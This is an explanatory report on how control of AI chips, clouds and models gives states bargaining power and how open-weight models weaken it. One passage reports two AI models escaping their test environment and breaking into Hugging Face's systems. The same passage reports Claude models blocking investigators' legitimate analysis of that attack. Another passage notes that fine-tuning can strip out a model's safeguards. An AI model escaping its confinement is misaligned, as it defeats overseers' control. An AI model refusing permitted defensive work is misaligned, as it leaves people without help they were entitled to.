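# AI compute as geopolitical leverage, and how open-weight models change it

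## What are AI compute and open weights?

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of it is in the United States or owned by American companies, with China a distant second. Nearly all the best chips come from a supply chain of a few firms in a few places. A government with authority over that chain can threaten to cut off another country, or offer it access in exchange for concessions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken part of that power because no government can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. How much they weaken it depends on which parts of an AI system can be copied as files and which are hardware that must be manufactured, shipped and installed.

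### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them. AI chips do this arithmetic by running thousands of operations at once. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed to draw images. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100 GPU at its release in 2022. Newer chips have overtaken the H100, but analysts still measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would deliver the same performance.

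Training is the computation that produces a model. The numbers in the list, which engineers call weights, start out roughly random. The chips process a piece of text, use the model to predict what comes next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of fragments of text takes far more arithmetic than one chip could finish. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations on the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of that size would need about two months at full speed. In practice it needs longer, because chips are idle part of the time until data arrives from other chips.

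Companies put many chips in one place to reduce the time they spend waiting for each other, since chips working on a single job must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre, and needs liquid cooling. Developers can split a training run between sites to use spare electricity wherever it is available, but each additional link adds a possible point of failure.

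Inference is the computation that runs a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests or carry out tasks. Each request occupies a small group of chips for a few seconds and is independent of the others, so a provider can spread requests over many buildings. Unlike a training run, which ends, a service needs chips for as long as people use it, and more chips as the number of users grows. The data centre can also be very far from its users. A signal travels the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a leading model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so a user in Tokyo will not notice the delay.

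The line between training and inference has blurred somewhat. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists research experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning among the reasons AI companies need chips. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights based on the grades. Much of today's training therefore consists of running inference and grading the output.

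### From sand to answer

Several industries stand between raw silicon and a chatbot's reply. The table runs from the bottom of the chain to the top.

| Layer | What it supplies | Leading names |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Equipment that prints circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines |
| Fabrication | The processor itself | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
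| Memory | Fast storage beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Chip design | The blueprint | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China |
| Data centres and power | Buildings, cooling, networks, electricity | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and other operators |
| Models | The weights | OpenAI and Anthropic (closed); DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral (open-weight) |
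| Applications | The product that the user sees | Chatbots, or programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code |

Designing a leading chip takes a year or more, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends the files to a fabrication plant, which makes the chips on thin silicon discs 30 centimetres across. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch away the material that the coating leaves bare. The plant repeats this cycle for each layer, over hundreds of steps. The plant then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Epoch AI considers this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025.

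None of these steps expands quickly. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that chip production limits how fast AI computing can grow and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If one supplier turns a buyer away, the buyer will rarely find another with chips to spare.

The supply chain for AI compute also includes electricity. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

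### How export controls reach chips made abroad

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign person or place. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these rules for commercial technology. An exporter must first determine whether the regulations cover an item, and then whether it needs a licence given the buyer, the destination country and the intended use.

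Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts, because of how it was made. The rule covers a chip if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers a chip if the plant that made it, or any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, is the direct product of such technology. Advanced factories everywhere use American design software and tools, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip.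 The version for advanced computing applies to chips bound for "any location worldwide", a scope that BIS kept when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Many chips covered by the regulations can go to allied countries without a licence. But because American law covers them, BIS can add a licence requirement by amending a list. It did so in the same revision for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere.

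Manufacturers follow the rule because they want to keep their American tools and customers. When American controls restricted its access to TSMC, the Chinese technology company Huawei could still turn to a separate manufacturing chain, which by Epoch AI's count supplied roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

For a long time the controls had a gap for remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. BIS had always treated shipping hardware and offering software for download abroad as exports. But in 2009 it advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not legally import them. The November 2026 rule narrows the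 gap by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Large" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 in both cases. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, less than one percent of the cluster that trained Grok 4.

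### One request, two routes

A model's weights are information, unlike the physical things in the chain up to the data centre. At eight bits (one byte) per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Suppose a trade ministry official outside the United States and China asks a closed model to summarise a contract. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access as an online service. The company behind the application she uses can close the ministry's account or not offer the product in her country. The model's developer can reject the ministry's credentials, use filters to block some requests, and train the model to decline others. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them can refuse to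 run the job. A government with authority over any of these companies, or over the land where the data centre stands, may be able to order a refusal. All of this applies again to her next request, even if this one goes through.

With an open-weight model, most of the chances to refuse come earlier. The developer could have declined to publish the weights, and a repository such as Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, could have declined to host them. Once the ministry has downloaded the weights, neither can stop it from using them. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, and a large model needs at least several data-centre chips. If the ministry buys them, the seller or the exporting government can block the sale, but stopping chips that already run in the ministry's own building is much harder. If it rents them, the cloud company and the government with authority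 over that company can refuse service at any time, just as with a closed model.

If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, the contract never leaves the building and the developer never learns of the request. The model may still decline to answer because of its training, but the ministry can fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further on new data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warn that users can fine-tune a model to alter its behaviour and strip out its safeguards at minimal cost, and that a developer cannot take back weights it has released. They present this as a danger of open release, but it is also what makes open weights attractive to a government that fears being cut off.

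Hugging Face ran into a refusal in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the company's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. The investigators made headway with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version that Nvidia had compressed. A developer's safety policy blocked the work without any government involvement, but a ministry denied access to a model would need the same solution, which is another set of weights and chips to run them on.

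American export law also treats published weights differently from secret ones. With a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, the regulations don't cover software and technology that have been made available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting them on an open website is enough. Weights that anyone may download and pass on appear to fit that description. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, created a control category for certain model weights. But the government never enforced the scheme, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, formally rescinds it.

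### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call these models "open-source", which usually overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* for systems that people are free to use, study, modify and share. To meet this definition, a developer must release the full training code as well as the weights. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data, their code or both, so recipients can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

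Licences also vary. Some developers use standard software licences such as MIT or Apache, which mainly cover copyright and redistribution. Others write their own terms and forbid particular uses. The analyst firm RedMonk describes a four-tier scheme in which such models count only as "weights available", the least open tier. These bans are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. A developer can sue over a breach but can't switch the model off. A bank or a ministry with assets abroad may still take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, so a state that plans to rely on a downloaded model has a reason to choose one under an MIT or Apache licence.

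## How concentrated is AI compute, and which states control it?

About 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. These are the newest estimates by location, from a database of chip imports in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which the group launched in October 2026 and updated on 12 November. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch tracks chips as they leave Taiwan, because factories there package nearly all advanced AI chips and so most of the world's supply crosses Taiwan's customs border. The American share of new compute is still rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

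The size of the world total is less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This figure is a running total of chip sales, which Epoch AI infers from company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It is probably too low. In Stanford's chart, the stock grows by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only half a million in the fourth, which suggests that most of the fourth quarter's sales were missing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total nearer 20 million.

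Both figures are now well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI processors, about a tenth of the world's AI computing power nine months earlier.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

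The 71 percent by owner and the 72 percent by location are nearly equal only by coincidence. The five companies keep some of their chips abroad. Other companies, such as xAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own chips in the United States, so total American ownership is higher than 71 percent.

As Epoch points out in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers run their models on other companies' chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This makes it easy for the US government to influence the American industry, since orders to half a dozen cloud companies would affect most of the leading developers.

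### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 percent

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects first released in April 2026, opens with the often-repeated figure that the United States and China together have 90 percent of the world's AI compute. CNAS took the figure from data that Epoch AI published in 2025, so it isn't an independent estimate. Epoch estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15 percent. The newer import data give the two countries 82 percent together.

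Estimates of China's share vary more than estimates of the American one, mostly because they count different things.

| China's share | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Computing performance | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
| About 10% | Computing performance | Chips delivered to China or made there since 2022 |
| 11.5% | Electrical power | Chips that Chinese companies own |
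| 15% | Computing performance | Publicly known clusters in China, May 2025 |
| 18% | Number of chips | Chips in China |

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on the unit used, because the average chip in China is weaker and less efficient than the average chip elsewhere. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of their performance, according to 何, so each chip has roughly half the performance of one outside China. Measuring compute by electricity also overstates China's share. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts and around 5 percent in H100-equivalents. Its chips therefore need more than twice the world's average electricity for the same rated performance. Even the 5 percent may be too high, because Epoch converts chips at their highest advertised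 speed, which Huawei's processors may not reach in practice.

Smuggling, however, raises China's share. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the world's stock was about 20 million, adding the median would raise the Chinese-owned share from 5 percent to about 8, and adding the top of the range would raise it to 13. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. In *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (December 2026) conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

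Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, which no estimate of China's share includes. Epoch AI leaves this rented capacity out of both its ownership figures and its smuggling estimate. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, the statistics assign that compute to Malaysia or to the American company that owns the chips.

The 15 percent figure has a different weakness, which is that it comes from publicly reported clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the dataset, estimates that the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of global AI supercomputer performance, but considers the split between countries broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same kind of data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China discloses so little. But the sample may also exaggerate the two leaders' combined share, because it consists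 of large clusters and they have most of those.

A reasonable guess is that China holds around a tenth of the world's AI compute and can use somewhat more. Even at 15 percent, it would have a fifth as much as the United States. The number of data centres is a poor measure of AI compute, because a building full of ordinary web servers counts the same as a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Stanford's report lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and only 449 in China.

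Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031, measured in gigawatts, the United States will have a little under 70 percent, China 15 percent, Europe slightly above 5 percent, and all other countries about 11 percent, largely because of projects in the Gulf, India and South Korea. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States.

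### Compute North, South and Desert

National totals do not show where a company without its own chips could rent some. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) addresses this with a census of public clouds, the services that rent computers to any paying customer. Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, each a group of data centres in one area, and tell customers what hardware each region offers. The researchers recorded which regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered GPUs, and which kind.

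"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorted countries into three groups. Compute North countries host chips good enough for developing models. Compute South countries host older chips, which are more useful for running finished models. Compute Desert countries have no AI chips in any public cloud. TIME reported that China had more cloud regions with GPUs than the United States, but eight American regions offered H100s and no Chinese region did. These counts cover only what the cloud companies advertised, and China did have H100s, some of them from the black market.

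The group later added three European providers and repeated the exercise with data from the end of 2024. The New York Times published the results in 2025. Only 32 countries had AI data centres of this kind. American companies operated 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Africa and South America had almost none. The OECD maps AI compute with the same method.

Because the census covers only public clouds, it leaves out government supercomputers and the chips that Meta and xAI keep for their own use. It also counts a small hub the same as a huge one. American companies have a little over twice as many hubs as Chinese companies, but the five largest American companies alone own about fourteen times as much computing power as Chinese companies do. The Oxford studies are therefore a good guide to where compute can be rented, but they don't give a reliable picture of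 how much exists.

Places without a hub can still have some access to compute. At the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, a professor runs ageing AI chips in a converted room that is one of the country's most advanced AI facilities. Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents chips outside Africa. Its staff do most of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

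### Four kinds of control

In a follow-up study, which a Chinese site reposted as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), the Oxford researchers asked how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries its owners come from, and which countries the chip designers come from. It helps to add a question about the operator, since the company that runs a data centre or its cloud service may not own it, and to extend the question about designers to the whole supply chain. This gives four kinds of control, based on territory, ownership, operation and the supply chain.

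Territory gives a state the most direct control over compute. The state where a data centre stands can inspect it, refuse it permits, cut off its electricity or seize the machines. The owner of the chips has the right to decide who uses them and, if export rules allow, where they go next. A government that buys chips has this right itself. Otherwise, it has to work through an owner subject to its laws.

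An operator's home state can regulate it even when it acts abroad, because international law allows states to regulate their own nationals, including companies. The United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to give the government data on request, wherever they store it. The fourth kind of control, over upstream supply, belongs to the states that can block new chips or the machines and materials used to make them.

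Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far the third kind extends. They searched news reports, government announcements and industry sources for data-centre projects outside the United States and found 775 in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, and those operated by companies from the host country made up 11 percent.

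These numbers are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, included projects that were only planned, and used investment as a proxy for computing power. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value, and China in particular reports little. Even if all the unknown operators were local, though, American companies would run about as much as local ones.

A legal claim to regulate a data centre is weaker than control of it. Several states can have claims on the same building, and Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control by itself. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, while production in Switzerland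 accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four through production in the country.

Governments that build their own data centres gain the first two kinds of control and often the third, but rarely the fourth. In CNAS's index, Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of government-backed infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

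### Who can interfere with a data centre in Malaysia?

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia. A Malaysian firm owns the building, and the cloud company owns the chips inside. Nvidia designed the chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with South Korean memory. A Chinese app company rents some of them to train a model.

| State | Its hold | What it could do | When that takes effect |
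|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory | Cut the power, revoke permits, seize the machines | At once |
| United States | The operator's and chip owner's home law | Order the cloud company to drop the customer or shut down the service | Within hours |
| United States | Export rules on the chips | Refuse licences for more chips, or for moving the existing ones to another country | At the next order or move |
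| China | The customer's home law | Forbid the app company to keep its data or train its model abroad | As soon as the company complies |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Stop shipments of finished chips | When the data centre needs new or replacement chips |
| South Korea, Netherlands | Memory, lithography machines | Slow the production of future chips | Months or years later |

Malaysia can close the data centre but can't force the American company to keep it running. If Malaysia seized the building and the company withdrew its engineers and software, the government would have the chips but not the service that ran on them. It could try to run the chips with its own staff, but it would still depend on Nvidia for spare parts.

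If Alibaba owned the chips and ran the data centre instead, China could give orders to the operator. The United States could not do so directly, but its export rules would still cover the chips. This is common. In the Oxford count, all but three of the hubs Chinese companies operated abroad used Nvidia chips, so both governments had some control over the same machines.

Authority over territory also depends on knowing what crosses the border. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reads the gap as a sign of smuggling, though trade figures alone can't prove it.

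Many governments worry most about the operator. CNAS (2026) describes fears that Washington could use American cloud companies to read foreign data or switch off foreign services, though it says these fears may be overblown. It recommends confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without revealing it to the cloud provider. This protects against spying but not against a shutdown, because the provider can still turn off the machine.

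### The supply chain behind both leaders

Neither the United States nor China makes its best chips alone. TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI processor, including Nvidia's and AMD's, and does much of the packaging. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts its share of all advanced chips at about 90 percent. Epoch AI tracks three components as critical for AI chips: advanced processor wafers, a packaging process called CoWoS, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC supplies the first two.

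Packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, but processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating that year, but an Arizona plant that made only processors would not ease either constraint. For memory, the United States has Micron as a partial alternative to the two South Korean makers, but it has no such alternative for fabrication.

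ASML in the Netherlands, further back in the chain, has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography and needs Dutch government permission for some exports. PauseAI's *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a map by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, lists a remote kill switch on these machines, which would extend the supplier's control past delivery. Japan's part is spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and Nikon makes older types of lithography machines.

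American companies have also committed to this supply chain for years to come. According to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*, the new factories in the United States still depend on TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, so moving a factory to a country does not give that country the technology.

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, those already installed would keep running, but the damage would come quickly because most AI compute is new. At growth of 2.5 times a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old, so a country that could not buy more would soon fall behind any that could. In a war over Taiwan, no country could buy much. The United States would keep its large lead in installed chips but lose its main source of new ones.

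Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. China has its own chip industry, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and an even smaller percentage later if it loses access to foreign memory.

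China has some upstream power of its own. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, and China has some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Losing even a small share of purchases can stop a production line if no other supplier makes the part, so the 5 percent probably understates the disruption if China refused to sell.

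## When does control of compute give a state bargaining power?

A state that can cut another off from chips, clouds or models has bargaining power only if the other state would rather make concessions than lose access. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to get a government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do. The target compares how well off it would be if it complied with how well off it would be if it refused, and the difference is the most the controlling state can demand. The controlling state can increase that difference by threatening to make refusal worse or offering to make compliance better.

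### Unequal dependence

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of this kind of power. It was prompted by Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. Hirschman, an economist, argued that power comes from differences in the size and make-up of countries' trade. Suppose a small country sends 40 percent of its exports to a large neighbour, but these make up only 2 percent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, the small country has to find new buyers for a large share of its exports, while the neighbour is hardly affected.

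AI services fit this pattern well. A country whose banks and ministries have built their software on an American model depends on the developer far more than the developer depends on that country. Similarly, a cloud company with customers in a hundred countries, or a chip designer with a queue of buyers, depends far less on any one customer than that customer depends on it.

Across trade as a whole, however, the United States has less influence over its trading partners than the size of its economy would suggest, while China has outsized influence. The economists Yang and Liu found this in a test of Hirschman's predictions, described in Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

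This may be partly because American power comes from a few specialised industries. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) argue that the economies of scale and specialisation that make trade profitable also make all other partners poor substitutes for the dominant one. They estimate that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

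### Chokepoints and panopticons

Hirschman's theory compares two countries at a time, so it leaves out a third country's power to block chip sales between them. Washington can stop a Taiwanese processor from reaching a Malaysian buyer even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain that businesses looking for efficiency build networks that run through a few hubs, because a hub often becomes more useful or cheaper as more people use it. A state with legal authority over a hub can then deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. They call using a network position in this way "weaponised interdependence", and Drezner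 (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. In the 1970s, the bank that later became Citibank was developing its own system, and its competitors worried about depending on it, so a group of European and American banks built SWIFT as a cooperative alternative. By 2016, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It had also become a hub that governments could use. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make SWIFT hand over information and cut off users.

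Farrell and Newman found the panopticon effect on the internet, but not the chokepoint effect. American agencies collected huge amounts of data from technology companies and undersea cables. But Washington had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries out of the network, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. A state therefore needs laws and agencies that let it use a hub, as well as legal authority over it.

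The two effects apply unevenly to AI.

| What the dependent state uses | Can the controlling state cut it off? | Can the controlling state watch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in its own data centres | Only from new chips | Hardly, unless the sale came with reporting duties |
| Chips rented from a foreign cloud | Yes, at once | Yes: the cloud company knows who rents how much |
| A closed model | Yes, at once | Yes: requests pass through the developer's systems |
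| An open-weight model on its own chips | Not from the copy it has | No |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the theory to frontier models and identifies the hub as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. It also describes a case of the panopticon effect. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic could notice only because the agent ran as an online service. The company is the first to see such activity, so a government needs either a law or the company's cooperation to see it too.

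### What leverage requires

Whether control of compute gives a state leverage depends on five conditions: there are few suppliers, the target has only poor alternatives, the government can direct its firms, it can bear its own losses, and it can credibly promise to restore access if the target gives in.

According to Clayton and colleagues, a state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so it loses more power when its market share falls from 100 percent to 90 than when it falls from 60 to 50. They conclude that dependent states could gain much of the security they want by modestly diversifying their suppliers. If the suppliers are in several countries, those countries also have to act together. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 critique of American policy, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants in the chip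 controls who still resist parts of them.

A fallback is the target's best alternative if it loses access. The target could buy from someone else, use older equipment, smuggle, or go without. Clayton and colleagues give the example of ASML's lithography machines. A threat to withhold them from China is powerful only as long as China can't buy or build close substitutes.

A government cannot always easily direct a firm based in its territory. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but according to Farrell and Newman, the European Union's financial regulation is so fragmented that the EU could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States, by contrast, has an agency and a body of law designed to control chips, and an order in June 2026 showed that it could use the same law to restrict access to a running model.

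The Cairo Review estimates that American controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. This is probably too high for AI chips alone, because as long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it cannot sell in one country to buyers in another. Retaliation is a more serious problem. By May 2025 China had responded to the controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which threatened to halt production at electric-car makers and other companies that had nothing to do with AI.

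Leverage differs from denial because it includes a promise to restore access. A late 2024 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment distinguishes a strategy of control, which keeps the best AI technology within a small group of allies, from a strategy of leverage, which trades it for concessions. These might be security rules for data centres, weaker ties to Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military bases. A state that wants to slow a rival down whatever the rival does cannot expect concessions, because it has nothing to offer in return.

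A state that is willing to sell compute can still look unreliable if it is slow to license exports. The Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, yet its partner Microsoft still waited a long time for licences to ship components. Emirati sources told the Carnegie Endowment that the Chinese government used the delay as evidence that the United States was an arrogant and unreliable partner. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that a dominant state can preserve its power by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries are then more willing to join its network.

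### A simple model

Suppose that access is worth F a year to a dependent state and that its fallback is worth O a year. If denial would last D years and switching to the fallback would cost S, the most that the state should concede to keep its access is about

(F − O) × D + S

A state without access should pay at most the same sum to get it, excluding the switching cost. D depends on how long the controlling state would keep denying access and how soon the target could replace what it had lost.

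In an illustrative example, F = 100, S = 10, and the fallback improves from 20 to 80 because a good open-weight model becomes available.

| Length of denial | Poor fallback (O = 20) | Good open model (O = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 250 | 70 |
| Five weeks (0.1 years) | 18 | 12 |

The open model removes almost three-quarters of the leverage from a long denial but only a third from a short one, because most of the harm from a short denial is the disruption of switching models. Preparation reduces this disruption. If the state has already installed the open model and tested the changeover, S might fall from 10 to 2, and the five-week threat would be worth 4 instead of 12.

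The value of 80 also assumes that the state has its own chips to run the open model. If it rents chips from a company under the controlling state's authority, O could drop back towards 20 or below.

The formula assumes that the threat and the promise are certain. Let p be the probability that refusing leads to denial, and q the probability that conceding preserves access. A target that refuses suffers the full loss with probability p. A target that concedes gives up the value of the concession and still suffers the full loss with probability 1 − q. The target should therefore concede at most (p + q − 1) times the full loss. If both probabilities are 0.9, the limit falls from 250 to 200. If p stays at 0.9 but the target thinks the promise has only a 0.5 probability of being kept, the limit falls to 100. If the controlling state is sure to deny access even after a concession, q is zero and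 the target should concede nothing.

The Carnegie Endowment warns that American officials could misjudge their leverage in either direction, giving the technology away for minor concessions or asking too much and losing the deal to China. In the example, an official who had not noticed the new open model might still think the target's limit was 250 and demand 150. The target would refuse because its limit is now 70.

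The model leaves out some things that matter to governments. A government that gives in once may face another demand later, and voters may punish it for yielding at all. Both are reasons to refuse even when the model's calculation favours conceding.

### Flows and stocks

Denial hurts a target sooner when it cuts off a flow, something the target has to keep receiving, than when the target has a stock it can keep using and would only fall behind. Online access to a closed model is a flow that can stop within minutes. New chips and new open-weight models are also flows, but installed chips and downloaded weights are stocks that the target keeps.

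Denying a state new chips therefore hurts it gradually. It keeps the compute it already has but falls further behind each month. If compute elsewhere keeps growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, a state that would otherwise have kept pace will have 63 percent of the compute it would have had after six months, 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two.

If the benefit is proportional to the amount of compute, such a state would lose about 35 of the model's units in the first year and 74 in the second. A state that lost online access to models and had a poor fallback would lose 80 each year, starting on the first day. The estimate of 35 is probably too high, because a state short of chips would give up its least valuable uses first.

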